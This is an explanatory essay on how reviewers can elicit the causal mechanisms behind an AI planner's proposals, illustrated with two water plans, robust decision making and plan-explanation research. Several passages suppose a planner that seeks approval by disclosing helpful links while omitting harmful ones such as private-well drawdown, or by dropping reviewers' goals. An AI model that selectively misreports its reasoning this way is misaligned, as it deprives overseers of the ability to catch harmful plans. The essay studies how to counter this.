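# Eliciting the causal mechanisms an AI planner relied on, so that reviewers can model them

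## Why reviewers may lack the mechanism a plan depends on

Eliciting a planner's causal mechanisms means getting an AI system that proposes plans to reveal the chains of cause and effect through which it expects those plans to work. Reviewers need this when they have to judge a plan before it is carried out. Suppose an AI system proposes how a dry region should manage its water. The reviewers cannot try the plan on the real region and then undo it, so they test it in a computer model. If the plan works, or does harm, through a causal link that the model lacks, the test gives the wrong result, and nothing in the output shows that a link is missing.

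The *planner* is the AI system that proposes a plan and predicts its consequences. The *reviewers* are the people, with any AI tools they use, who decide whether the plan goes ahead. They test it in a *simulator*, an explicit model in which they can run a plan to see what it does. The planner predicts the consequences of actions with its own *world model*, which may be a separate component or implicit in the weights of a neural network. A *mechanism* is a chain of causal links by which an action brings about an outcome.

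### One system proposes, others check, people choose

Eric Drexler, of the Centre for the Governance of AI at the University of Oxford, calls an arrangement of this kind the open agency model. He contrasts it with an older picture of advanced AI, in which a single powerful agent plans internally, possibly in secret, and then acts. In an open agency, people give a goal as a prompt to generative models, such as large language models, which produce many different plans. Separate critics compare and evaluate the plans and help people choose one. Task-specific agents then carry out the plan in small steps, within a budget and a schedule, while independent monitoring guides revisions.

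Drexler warns against reading these roles as a ranking of ability, because one very capable model could fill any or all of them. He also expects planners to improve as their world models improve. So a planner may well have learned things about a region that the builders of its simulator never considered. For example, it might have inferred from soil surveys, well-drilling records and lawsuits over water rights a link that no hydrologist has written into the regional model.

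Drexler counts readable plans as an advantage of open agencies. The components that execute a plan must be able to read it as a series of actions, and he says, with a caveat, that people can probably read it too. He adds that "poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection". But a plan can be clear as a set of instructions without any explanation of why the instructions would work. An operator could follow "Flood these fields from December to February, then pump 20 units from these wells in July" without knowing where the 20 units come from.

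### How reviewers stress-test a plan

For some systems, such as an aircraft wing in an airflow, engineers can check a model's predictions by experiment and then trust it. Models of most systems that concern policymakers can't be checked this way. In *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis*, a note for the US Army from the research institute RAND, Bankes (1992) argued that analysts should treat a single run of such a model as a computational experiment rather than a forecast. The run shows what would follow if the model's assumptions held. Analysts therefore make many runs under different assumptions, using several models where they can. From this collection of runs, called an *ensemble*, they hope to draw conclusions that hold whichever plausible model is right.

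Robust Decision Making, or RDM, turns this idea into a procedure. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes it as running the analysis backward, from a proposed plan to the futures in which that plan would fail. Decision-makers first set out their goals, their options and the uncertainties they face. Analysts then run the plan in a model hundreds or thousands of times, each time under different assumptions. They search the results statistically for the combination of conditions that best separates failures from successes. The decision-makers then weigh possible remedies against their costs, and often start again with an amended plan.

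RAND applied the method to a long-range water plan that the Inland Empire Utilities Agency in Southern California adopted in 2005. The plan would raise groundwater use by 75 percent and recycled water use by 600 percent, and it did not account for climate change. RAND ran it through 200 cases to the year 2030, counting a case as a failure if the total cost, including shortages, was at least 20 percent above the agency's best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 cases. Analysts had varied six uncertain factors, and the plan failed only when three of them turned out badly together: precipitation fell by 10 percent or more, the amount of precipitation that percolates into the aquifers fell by 3 percent or more, and climate affected imported water more than the agency expected.

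That result is useful, and more specific than a warning that the climate might change. But the search could identify percolation as one of the factors linked to poor outcomes only because the analysts had put it into the model and let it vary before the first run. If their model had contained no path from rain to aquifer, the same statistical search over the same number of cases could not have found it.

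### Two plans for a dry region

Suppose a region needs 100 units of water a year but gets only 80 from rivers and reservoirs in a dry year. The reviewers want to close the 20-unit gap without running down the aquifer beneath the region, and the planner offers them two plans.

Plan A floods fallow fields in winter with runoff that would otherwise leave the region. Some of this water sinks through the soil and recharges the aquifer, and in summer the region pumps 20 units of it back up. With the 80 units from the surface, that makes 100. The reviewers' simulator has no link from flooded fields to groundwater. In the simulator, the winter water goes to waste, the wells have nothing extra to draw on, and the dry year ends with a shortage of 20, so the reviewers reject the plan.

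Plan B raises the price of metered water, and metered use falls from 100 units to 80. The simulator counts all 20 units as saved, so use matches supply and the reviewers approve the plan. The planner's world model includes a mechanism that the simulator lacks. When piped water becomes expensive, people who can switch to unmetered private wells do so. In that model, this switch accounts for 15 of the 20 units. Real use therefore falls only to 95 units, 15 of which now come from the aquifer.

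| | Plan A: winter flooding | Plan B: higher price |
|---|---|---|
| Link the simulator lacks | flooded fields to groundwater | higher price to private wells |
| Result in the simulator | shortage of 20 | use of 80, no shortage |
| Result with the link | no shortage | use of 95, of which 15 from the aquifer |
| Reviewers' decision | reject | approve |

The example assumes that the planner is right about both links. A real planner could be wrong, in which case the simulator's verdict might be better. Either way, the reviewers cannot consider whether the planner is right, because they do not know that its prediction and theirs differ over a causal link.

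### Why more runs do not find a missing link

Running a simulator more often, over wider ranges, does not add a mechanism it leaves out. For Plan A, write *D* for the region's demand, *W* for the surface supply and *R* for the recharge that the wells recover. The true shortage is *D* − *W* − *R*, but the simulator computes *D* − *W*, in effect setting *R* to zero in every run. If the reviewers vary demand between 95 and 105 and surface supply between 75 and 85, the simulated shortage ranges from 10 to 30, and the plan fails in every run. With 20 units of recharge included, the same assumptions give anything from a shortage of 10 to a surplus of 10. Going from two hundred runs to ten thousand would show the reviewers more exactly how the results spread between 10 and 30, but would never produce a run in which the plan works.

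Plan B is worse in one respect, because here the analysis returns a finding that looks informative. When the fall in metered use varies between 15 and 25 units and surface supply stays at 80, total use in the simulator is between 75 and 85. A search for the conditions of failure then finds that the plan succeeds whenever metered use falls by at least 20. That threshold is false, because if three quarters of every reduction moves to private wells, total use stays between about 94 and 96 across the whole range. Metered use would then have to fall by 80 units to save 20.

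The problem in both cases is *structural uncertainty*, which is doubt about which variables and causal links a model should contain, rather than about the values of its parameters. In *False Precision, Surprise and Improved Uncertainty Assessment*, Parker and Risbey describe a climate modeller who knows that starting conditions, parameter values and model structure all make his forecast uncertain, but who varies only the starting conditions in his ensemble. The actual change in temperature may then fall outside the ensemble's range, which he could have anticipated. Parker and Risbey distinguish such known gaps from "unknown unknowns", factors that an analyst has not recognised as potentially relevant. They also discuss Reliability Ensemble Averaging, a climate science technique that assigns zero probability to any range of outcomes that none of the models in use predicts. A similar method,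 applied to the simulated runs of Plan A, would put its chance of success at zero.

Leaving a factor at zero has reversed the conclusion of a policy analysis. In 2007 the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. Lempert and colleagues recount that the Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had no way of representing what a future Congress might do, so they assumed it would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. On that assumption, the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. RAND varied the compensation from zero to 100 percent of uninsured losses, along with sixteen other factors, and found that the guarantee would save taxpayers money over a very wide range of assumptions. Almost any figure other than zero would have changed the two agencies' answer. This omission was easy to repair because everyone involved knew that Congress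 might pay, whereas the reviewers of the water plans don't know which factor is missing.

Advocates of exploratory modelling recognise the need to vary the models as well as their parameters. Lempert and colleagues' definition of deep uncertainty includes not knowing, or not agreeing on, the best model for relating actions to consequences. *Better Robustly Right than Accurately Wrong* describes a version of the approach that simulates sets of alternative models. This helps where experts disagree. If one hydrologist thinks that flooded fields recharge the aquifer and another doubts it, the reviewers can build both models and run Plan A in each. But somebody has to propose the link before the reviewers can model it. *Validation of exploratory modeling* (1994) identifies the method's central difficulty as choosing a finite sample of models and cases from an infinite set of possibilities, and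 the sample can only include models that somebody has thought to specify.

Bankes observed that modellers have a strong tendency to represent in detail whatever can be modelled well and to ignore the rest, which biases the results. A water model might therefore include flow through metered pipes, which is easy to model and has years of data, but omit households' decisions to drill wells, which are hard to model and leave little data if the wells are unmetered.

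A groundwater model that lacks a causal link can often still fit the historical record. Bredehoeft (2003), in *From Models to Performance Assessment*, notes that analysts can often calibrate a wrong or incomplete conceptual model adequately, that is, adjust its parameters until it reproduces past measurements. *Ground-water models cannot be validated* (1992) holds that testing can show a groundwater model to be wrong but can never prove it right. Past data are even less help with an unprecedented plan, which is the kind most likely to depend on a link those data could not have revealed. If the region has never flooded its fields on any scale, its records contain no trace of the resulting recharge, and a simulator without that link fits them just as well as one with it. If water has always been cheap, the records show nobody switching to private wells to avoid high prices.

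It is hard to say how often a model's structure is wrong. Bredehoeft (2005), in *The conceptualization model problem*, estimates that new data overturned the prevailing conceptual model in 20 to 30 percent of groundwater model analyses. He calls the evidence limited, and the figure covers errors of any kind in the conceptual model, many of which would not change the verdict on a given plan. Still, it comes from a mature field that can rely on physical laws. He knows of no ready remedy beyond collecting as much data as is feasible, by every applicable method, and staying open to changing the model.

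### False rejection and false approval

Reviewers who are missing a link in the mechanism can make two kinds of error. They may reject a plan that would have worked, as with Plan A (a *false rejection*), or approve one that misses its goal or does harm, as with Plan B (a *false approval*).

False rejections are harder to learn from than false approvals. Nobody floods the fields, so nobody measures the recharge, and the simulator is used in the next review with the same gap and a record of apparently preventing a shortage. A false approval has consequences that people can observe, and open agencies and RDM both make use of this by acting in steps and watching the results, which can work well. When RAND modelled a version of the California agency's 2005 plan that kept the same near-term actions but added a check on supply and demand every five years, with corrections if the gap grew too large,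 the number of high-cost cases fell from nearly 120 to about 30. But this kind of monitoring depends on somebody choosing the right thing to measure. Under Plan B, the meters show a use of 80, exactly as the simulator predicted. The evidence of failure is in the level of the aquifer, and reviewers who don't know that a price can push people into private wells have little reason to connect that level to the plan.

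Choosing among many plans also makes false approval more likely. If a planner produces a hundred proposals and the reviewers keep those that score best in the simulator, they select for good plans, but also for plans that do harm through causal links the simulator lacks. Such a plan scores better than an equally harmful one whose damage the simulator represents. This happens even if the planner doesn't intend to deceive the reviewers.

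The planner's world model contains both of the links that the reviewers need, which makes the planner a possible source of the new information Bredehoeft recommends collecting. Most directly, reviewers can require the planner to state the mechanisms a plan relies on, meaning roughly those without which the planner would expect the plan to fail or would not have chosen it. They can also try to identify the mechanism without asking the planner, either by reading it from the network's activations (the internal numerical states it computes on the way to an output) or by inferring it from which plans the planner picks and passes over. Or they can give the planner the simulator and have it look for what is missing. Any link found in these ways is still only a hypothesis, but reviewers can now add it to the ensemble and vary its strength like any other uncertain quantity. Asking takes the least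 work and depends most on the planner's candour. A planner that aims to get its plans approved has reason to explain the recharge under Plan A and to leave out the wells under Plan B.

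## When a plan relies on a mechanism

A planner's world model may contain thousands of causal links, most of which make no difference to whether a given plan works. If the planner listed them all, reviewers could easily overlook the ones that matter. Reviewers need an exact test for which links, and so which mechanisms, a plan relies on.

### The deletion test

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) starts from the but-for test used in law, under which one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. To apply this test to a plan, reviewers write the planner's world model as a causal graph, with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects and an equation that gives each variable's value from its direct causes. They then delete an arrow and recompute the plan's result.

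Deleting an arrow needs a precise meaning, which the interventionist account of causation supplies. On this account, associated with the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward, X causes Y if changing X in the right way would change Y. The right way is an *intervention*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes as a "surgical" change, one that can affect Y only through X. In Pearl's version, an intervention replaces the equation for one variable and leaves all the others as they were. Deleting a link does the same to a single arrow. The variable at its head still responds to its other causes, but through this arrow it receives only what it would have received without the plan. (Setting the arrow's input to zero instead could mean an aquifer with no water in it, and then every plan would fail.)

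A plan relies on a link if deleting that link from the planner's world model makes the plan miss its goal or score worse than another plan the planner could have proposed.

Plan A fails when the link from flooding to recharge is deleted, because it then supplies 80 units against a demand of 100. The plan therefore relies on recharge.

Under Plan B, metered use falls by 20 units, of which 5 are a genuine saving and 15 come from the switch to private wells. Without the switch, metered use would fall only to 95, leaving the region 15 units short. Without the genuine saving, it would fall to 85, leaving the region 5 units short. Plan B therefore relies on both the saving and the switch, even though the switch drains the aquifer.

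That result depends on taking metered use as the goal. The reviewers also wanted to protect the aquifer, and by that standard Plan B fails in the planner's own world model before anyone deletes anything. The test has to use the goal or score that led the planner to propose the plan, which may differ from the reviewers' goal. If a planner knows about the private wells and still proposes Plan B, its goal probably does differ from theirs.

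A link can also matter because it makes a plan the best one available. Suppose Plan A costs 10 million dollars, but the floods leave silt that saves farmers 4 million in fertiliser. Lining the region's canals would also close the gap and would cost 8 million. The planner proposes Plan A because its net cost is 6 million. Without the link from silt to fertiliser, Plan A would still supply 100 units, but the planner would have proposed lining the canals.

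The test also covers mechanisms that work by removing an obstacle. Woodward (2002), in *What Is a Mechanism?*, gives the example of the bacterium *E. coli*, which produces enzymes for digesting lactose when lactose is present. A compound formed from lactose disables a protein that was blocking the genes for these enzymes. Production of the enzymes depends on the lactose, even though no energy obviously passes from the lactose to the enzymes. A water plan that sealed old drains under the fields would work in a similar way, by keeping water from escaping rather than adding more.

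If a world model predicts probabilities, deleting a link may only lower the plan's predicted chance of success. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one natural measure of this effect, the difference between an outcome's expected value under one intervention and under another. Reviewers would have to decide beforehand how large a drop counts as reliance.

### Plans with a backup

Suppose Plan A also includes a contract with a neighbouring region, which will sell up to 20 units if the wells fall short. If the reviewers delete only the recharge link, the contract supplies the missing 20 units, and if they delete only the contract, the wells still supply them. Supply drops to 80 units only if the reviewers delete both, so a planner asked about one link at a time could truthfully say that the plan relies on neither.

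They must therefore delete links in sets, looking for the smallest sets whose removal makes the plan fail. Halpern discusses a similar case, in which lightning strikes a forest and an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would have burned it down. Under his definition, the cause of the fire is the lightning and the match together, and each is only part of the cause. He also requires that a cause contain nothing superfluous. Otherwise, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would count as a cause too.

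The work of searching through sets grows quickly with the number of links. A graph with 20 links has 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and more than a million sets in all. In a large world model, reviewers could check only the small sets and any others they had reason to suspect.

Deleting sets shows what a plan's success depends on, but not how the planner expects the water to arrive. In another of Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's gets there first. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if she hadn't thrown, yet her throw is clearly the cause. Halpern gets this answer by holding some facts at their actual values while he removes the suspected cause. Billy's rock never hit the bottle, and if that stays fixed, the bottle survives when Suzy doesn't throw. Reviewers can likewise hold purchases under the contract at zero, as the planner predicts, and then delete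 recharge. Supply falls to 80, which shows that the planner expects recharge to provide the water and has the contract as a backup.

### Harmful side effects

Winter flooding may also wash nitrate from fertiliser into wells that people drink from. Plan A still supplies 100 units if that link is deleted, so the plan does not rely on it. If the planner's score penalises polluted wells, the plan scores better without the link. A planner that disclosed every mechanism the plan relies on, and nothing else, would leave out the nitrate, and the reviewers would approve the plan without knowing about the contamination risk.

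Plan B's private wells also do harm, but the plan appears to succeed because of them. Without the wells, the aquifer is spared but metered use stays above supply. The reviewers might keep Plan A and flood only unfertilised fields to avoid its harm, but they can't close off the private wells under Plan B and still expect metered use to fall to 80.

To find side effects, reviewers list the outcomes they care about, such as drinking-water quality and farm incomes, and compare what the planner predicts for each one if the plan is carried out and if it isn't. Where the predictions differ, reviewers trace the causal links responsible. This method finds harm only to outcomes that somebody has listed and that the planner's world model represents.

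### Predictions without a separable link

A planner can predict well without representing any mechanism. Woodward gives the example of a barometer. Its reading predicts storms because air pressure affects both, but nobody can cause a storm by moving the dial. Similarly, a planner might have learned from old records that wells tend to be full in summer after fields flood in winter. If wet winters caused both, its predictions would be accurate when the floods came naturally, but could fail badly when people flooded the fields on purpose in a dry winter.

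Two planners can also predict the same outcome from a plan but disagree about what causes it. Suppose both predict that flooding the fields with 40 units of runoff will let the wells yield 20. In one world model, flooding adds 20 units to the aquifer, and the wells yield whatever was added. In the other, flooding raises the aquifer and the wells' yield separately, with no link between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows algebraically that two such models can imply exactly the same correlations. However, their predictions differ when something intervenes on the aquifer. If a neighbouring town pumps out 10 of the added units in spring, the model with the link predicts a yield of 10, while the model without it still predicts 20. Accurate forecasts therefore don't prove that the planner's world model contains the link reviewers want to delete.

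The deletion test also assumes that the mechanism is *modular*, meaning that reviewers can change one link without changing the others. Woodward holds that if changing one part of a mechanism automatically changes how the other parts behave, the division into parts is probably wrong. The philosopher Cartwright lists Pearl and Woodward among those who hold that every causal system is modular. Even if they are right about the physical world, a neural network's representation of it may not be modular. The same weights may encode recharge, evaporation and crop growth, and a world model trained only to predict how well plans turn out may have no variable for the aquifer.

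For planners like these, the deletion test defines what reviewers are looking for but doesn't give them a procedure to run. Where there is no separable link, an honest planner would say that similar plans have worked in certain past cases and that it can't explain why. Reviewers should then treat its prediction as a correlation, and might ask for a small trial first.

### The region, the world model and the account

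A mechanism can be present in the region, in the planner's world model or in the account the planner gives. The deletion test concerns the world model. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, likewise assess every causal claim relative to a particular model, and they regard this as a strength of their definition. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (2011) accepts that such judgments are therefore partly subjective. This subjectivity is no drawback when reviewers want to know what a particular planner's prediction relies on, but the test doesn't show whether the prediction is true.

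The planner might expect 20 units of recharge and say so, when a layer of clay will hold the water near the surface. Its account is then honest but mistaken. It might expect households to switch to private wells but tell the reviewers that households will fix their leaking pipes, so that its account doesn't match its world model. Or it might rely on the correlation with wet winters but give a textbook explanation of recharge that happens to be true of the region. A field trial would then confirm the explanation, and the reviewers would trust the planner's next forecast more than they should. Because field trials only test whether an account is true of the region, reviewers also need evidence about the planner to tell whether the account matches its world model.

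### Assumption-Based Planning

RAND developed a similar test for plans that people make. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) calls an assumption important if its negation would lead to significant changes in an organisation's plans. It applies the test to a US Army concept for future warfare. The concept assumed that the Army would fight alongside other nations' forces, but this assumption was not important in this sense, because the Army's operations would stay the same if it fought alone. The assumption that the Army's long-range weapons would be effective was important, because the concept was in serious trouble without it. Dewar's later book of the same title calls such assumptions "load-bearing".

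Reviewers can negate assumptions to find conditions that a plan needs but the deletion test misses. Deleting a link restores the value it would have without the plan. The rivers and reservoirs supply 80 units with or without Plan A, so deleting their link to supply changes nothing. But if a dam upstream reduced that supply to 60, Plan A would leave the region 20 units short. Recharge is enough only if the river supply holds.

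People are often unaware of what their own plans assume. Dewar and colleagues read documents and interviewed the Army concept's developers, and identified 23 assumptions behind the concept, 15 explicit and 8 implicit. They printed nine as examples, and considered only the implicit ones among these arguably important. Dewar also recalls telling a manufacturer's head of planning in late 2000 that the company's plans seemed to assume the economic boom would continue. The man was taken aback, but agreed it would be prudent to think about a downturn. These reports come from the method's own developers, and Dewar admits it is hard to count the surprises the method has prevented. Still, they give reviewers a reason not to rely only on a planner's own list of assumptions. Reviewers can also take each choice in the plan and ask what would have to be true for it to be right.

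### What a usable disclosure contains

*Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) repeats the well-known observation that what counts as an explanation depends on what an agent already knows. Reviewers already know what is in their simulator, so a disclosure should start with the causal links that the planner relied on and the simulator lacks.

Philosophers of science have considered how much detail these links need. *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) describes a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce a change from some starting conditions to an end state. A complete description has no gaps between the stages, and the activities have an order, a rate and a duration. "Flooding the fields raises summer supply" leaves out everything between December and July. A description also has to stop at some level of detail. Molecular biologists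 usually stop at molecules and ions, not quantum physics, and reviewers can stop at the level their simulator can represent.

Woodward also requires that a model of a mechanism let its users see how the overall output varies when they change the inputs or the parts (quoted in *Woodward on mechanisms*, 2011). "Every 2 units of flooding add 1 unit of recharge" meets this requirement because the reviewers can put the ratio into the simulator and vary it, which they can't do with "Recharge will be sufficient." A usable disclosure for the two water plans might contain the following, with invented figures where the example has none.

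| | Plan A: winter flooding | Plan B: higher price |
|---|---|---|
| Links | flooded fields → soil → aquifer → wells → summer supply | higher price → private wells → lower metered use and a lower aquifer |
| Sizes | 40 units flooded, 20 recovered; any less and the plan fails | metered use falls by 20, of which 15 moves to wells |
| Delays | 8 weeks from field to aquifer; pumping in July | households switch over 6 to 18 months |
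| Conditions | sandy soil; enough winter runoff; 80 units from the surface | groundwater within reach; private wells stay unmetered |
| Early signs | water levels rise beside the flooded fields by March | drilling firms receive more orders |
| What would show it false | 40 units flooded, but no rise by the end of April | metered use falls by 20, but private pumping does not increase |
| Harmful side effects | nitrate in drinking wells | none beyond the loss of 15 units a year from the aquifer |

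The early signs correspond to what Dewar and colleagues call signposts: events or thresholds that clearly indicate that an assumption is becoming more or less secure. They describe how the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell considered building a platform in the North Atlantic on the assumption that gas prices would hold. Prices could collapse if European countries dropped an informal limit of 35 percent on the Soviet share of their oil and gas markets. Before prices moved, Shell's planners identified people who might lead a Soviet reform, among them Mikhail Gorbachev and an economist he brought to Moscow in 1985 as his chief economic adviser. This is an anecdote about a success, but it illustrates the value of watching an early link in the chain. Dewar and colleagues also prefer signposts that are hard to misrepresent. For an AI planner, that favours signs the reviewers can measure themselves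 over figures the planner reports.

An observation that would show a mechanism to be false should also distinguish it from other explanations. Either recharge or a wet spring could explain a summer supply of 100 units. A rise in groundwater beside the flooded fields, with no rise beside the dry ones, is much harder to explain without recharge. If the groundwater doesn't rise, the reviewers can check the intermediate stages to help find out why. Machamer and colleagues describe how scientists respond to a failed prediction by checking the starting conditions, locating the stage that went wrong and revising that part of the mechanism. If the water soaks into the soil but never reaches the aquifer, the reviewers can look for a layer of clay and correct only that stage in their simulator.

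## Requiring the planner to state its mechanisms

The most direct way to learn which mechanisms a plan relies on is to require the planner to state them, and to reject any plan that lacks an adequate account. Drexler's remark that poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection is an informal version of this rule. Reviewers have to decide what counts as adequate. If they ask for too little, the planner can comply without mentioning the private wells. If they ask for too much, they get thousands of irrelevant causal links, or reject good plans that the planner can't explain.

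Automated planning is the branch of AI in which a program searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Earlier programs explained a plan in terms of their own model. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) calls this a soliloquy, because the listener may have a different model. It defines explaining a plan as correcting the listener's model until the plan makes sense in it.

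### Explanation as a set of corrections

A planning model of this kind lists the facts that hold at the start, the goal, and the available actions. Each action has a cost, preconditions that must hold before anyone can take it, and effects. A plan's cost is the sum of its actions' costs, or infinite if the plan doesn't reach the goal. The lowest-cost plan that reaches the goal is *optimal*.

Write *P* for the planner's model and *H* for the human's. Let *C*(π, *M*) be the cost of plan π in model *M*, and *C*min(*M*) the cost of the cheapest plan in *M*. The planner proposes a plan that is optimal in *P*, but in *H* the same plan may fail or look needlessly expensive. An explanation is a set *E* of changes to *H*, each of which brings it closer to *P*, such that

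*C*(π, *H* + *E*) = *C*min(*H* + *E*).

The 2017 paper also accepts explanations that only bring the plan closer to optimal, but calls only those that satisfy the equation *complete*. *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2021) makes completeness part of the definition. It requires optimality, not just success, because the listener wants to know why the planner chose this plan over another.

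Their running example is a robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso, so the robot plans to pick up a block, tuck, drive and put the block down. Its operator doesn't know about these requirements, or that tucking lowers the torso, so they see the tuck as a wasted step.

The robot could report all three differences, but in a larger model the full list might be very long. The *minimal* complete explanation is the shortest one that makes the plan optimal in the operator's model. Here it is the single correction that moving requires a tucked arm. But a later correction can undo this explanation. If the operator learns that moving also requires a lowered torso, but still doesn't know that tucking the arm lowers it, the plan appears to lack a step. A *monotonic* explanation is one that no further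 correction towards the planner's model can undo. The shortest for Fetch is that moving requires a lowered torso and that tucking the arm lowers it.

To find a minimal explanation, a program starts with the human's model and tests whether the plan is already optimal there. If it isn't, the program tries single corrections, then pairs, then larger sets, and stops at the first set that makes the plan optimal. Among sets of equal size, it begins with corrections to actions in the planner's plan or in the plan the human would have expected. To find a monotonic explanation, the program works backwards from the planner's model, looking for the largest set of differences it can leave unexplained without ever making the plan suboptimal. The explanation consists of the remaining differences.

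Chakraborti and colleagues tried both searches on four problems in each of three standard test domains. They created the human's model by randomly deleting preconditions and effects from the planner's.

| Test domain | Differences between the models | Size of minimal explanation | Size of monotonic explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlocksWorld (stacking blocks) | 10 | 2 to 3 | 3 to 5 |
| Rover (an exploration vehicle) | 10 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 |
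| Logistics (moving cargo) | 5 | 4 to 5 | 4 to 5 |

Minimal explanations left out most of the differences between the two models in two domains, but almost none in the third. They were also slow to compute, because testing each set of corrections means solving a new planning problem. In BlocksWorld, the search took between 2 and 19 seconds when the models differed in three places, and between 48 seconds and nearly two hours when they differed in ten. A faster version, which replaces the test for optimality with quicker checks, returned only three corrections in two of the Logistics problems where a complete explanation needed five. A planner with a large world model would have to take similar shortcuts, so it could unintentionally omit a causal link that matters.

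### Tests with people

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues tested these definitions on people in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation: An Empirical Study* (2018). They simulated a rescue mission in which a robot inside a damaged building has current information about where rubble blocks the way, while its commander outside has an out-of-date map.

In the first of two studies, 22 participants played the robot and explained 12 plans each by marking corrections on the commander's map. Twelve could mark as much as they liked, and they mostly gave every difference, relevant or not, which the researchers had not expected. The researchers told the other ten to use as little information as possible, and they mostly produced minimal complete explanations. People can evidently explain plans this way when asked to be brief. But the researchers told everyone to annotate the map, so the study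 can't show that people would choose to explain a plan by correcting a model.

In the second study, 27 participants played the commander and judged whether each plan was the best available or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a correct answer and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for each explanation they requested. Participants who asked for explanations mostly judged correctly, and most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had increased. But about 40 percent of the time, participants did not ask about a plan that was suboptimal on their own map. Reviewers should therefore require disclosure with every plan rather than wait until one puzzles them.

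The researchers warned participants of a 400-point penalty for accepting a plan the robot could not carry out, but never showed them one. The results suggest that people can follow corrections from a robot whose map is right, but don't show that corrections help people catch a bad plan. If the robot's map had been wrong, the extra trust would have been a mistake.

### The empty explanation

In the water example, the simulator takes the place of the human's model. Suppose the planner's world model differs from the simulator by three links: from flooded fields to groundwater, from fertiliser to nitrate in drinking wells, and from a higher price to private wells. Suppose also no cheaper plan would work.

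In the simulator, Plan A leaves a shortage of 20 units, so its cost is infinite. Adding the recharge link makes the plan succeed, and the search stops. *E* contains exactly the link the reviewers needed to reconsider their rejection. It omits the nitrate because Plan A is optimal without it.

For Plan B, the search first checks whether the plan is already optimal in the simulator. It is, because metered use falls to 80 units, which matches supply. The search therefore stops without making any corrections, and the minimal complete explanation is the empty set. The planner has fully met the requirement, and the reviewers approve a plan that takes 15 units a year from the aquifer. A minimal explanation reveals a missing link only if the reviewers need that link to accept the plan, so it can correct a false rejection but does not protect against a false approval.

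The researchers designed their method to behave this way. In the second user study, participants who questioned a plan that was already optimal on their map got an empty explanation. *Expectation-Aware Planning* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2019) likewise counts a plan that needs no corrections as a valid solution. This makes sense for a robot that shares its commander's goal and only has to avoid confusing them. Even so, the study's participants asked for an explanation of such plans about a third of the time. The researchers attribute this to caution, which the scoring encouraged, and to the effort of working out whether a plan is optimal. Reviewers of a water plan would also have good reason to be cautious.

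The planner would have to disclose the private wells if it were arguing for a different plan. Suppose it proposes Plan A, which costs 10 million dollars, and the reviewers point out that Plan B, raising the price, would cost only 2 million. Adding recharge to the simulator no longer makes Plan A optimal, because Plan B also closes the gap and is cheaper. To show that Plan A is better, the planner has to add the private wells, which reveal that Plan B runs down the aquifer. Reviewers can therefore have a planner argue for each serious alternative, preferably a second planner with no stake in the first one's proposal.

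### What an adequate account has to include

In these planning models the goal is part of the model, so Sreedharan and colleagues allow an explanation to add or remove a goal. This is reasonable for a robot, because *H* represents what the operator believes about the robot's task, and the operator may have misunderstood it. But if the planner's goal is to reduce metered use, and the reviewers also want to protect the aquifer, the planner could "explain" Plan B by removing aquifer protection from the list of goals. The reviewers should set the goals themselves and let the planner correct only facts and causal links.

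Once they do so, requiring a monotonic explanation is enough to stop Plan B. A monotonic explanation must remain valid after every further correction, up to and including the planner's whole world model. That model contains the private wells, and Plan B fails the reviewers' goal when they are taken into account. Plan B therefore has no monotonic explanation, and an honest planner would have to tell the reviewers so.

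The shortest monotonic explanation could still omit the nitrate. It would do so if Plan A remained the best plan even after the reviewers accounted for polluted wells, because learning about the nitrate then couldn't overturn the choice. The reviewers would still want to know about it so that they could protect the wells.

A better requirement uses the list of outcomes that the reviewers drew up to find side effects. The reviewers run the plan in the simulator and give the planner the results. The planner then predicts each outcome itself. Wherever its prediction differs from the simulator's by more than an agreed margin, it states the mechanism responsible, even if the difference doesn't affect which plan is best. Under Plan B, the planner and the simulator both predict metered use of 80, but the planner predicts total use of 95, so it has to explain the other 15 units.

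| What the reviewers require | Disclosed for Plan A | Disclosed for Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest corrections that make the plan optimal | recharge | nothing |
| Monotonic explanation, with the reviewers' goals | recharge | no such explanation exists |
| Every difference that changes a listed outcome | recharge, nitrate | private wells |
| Every difference between the two models | all three links | all three links |

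The planner could disclose every link if there were only three. If there were thousands, an outcome-based account would be far shorter than a full list of links, though usually longer than a minimal explanation. However, it would cover only the listed outcomes, and a planner that wants approval has a reason to report total use of 80.

### When the planner knows more than the reviewers

Model reconciliation changes only the human's model, bringing it closer to the planner's. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that the planner's model may be wrong, and that the planner can only give explanations based on that model. If reviewers copied each correction into their simulator, they would replace their own errors with the planner's. They should instead vary the strength of each disclosed link across the ensemble.

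The 2017 paper also assumes that the planner knows the human's model. Reviewers can meet this assumption more easily than a robot's operator can, because they can give the planner their simulator as a file. However, they also know things that are not in the simulator. For example, one of them may have a private well. Sreedharan and colleagues handle such uncertainty by looking for an explanation that works for every model the person might have. With *k* uncertain items there are 2^*k* such models, but the program only has to test two. If the plan succeeds in the model least favourable to reaching the goal, and is optimal in the most favourable one, which is also the most favourable to rival plans, it is optimal in all of them. With 16 possible models, this took 292 seconds, compared with 936 for finding a separate explanation for each model.

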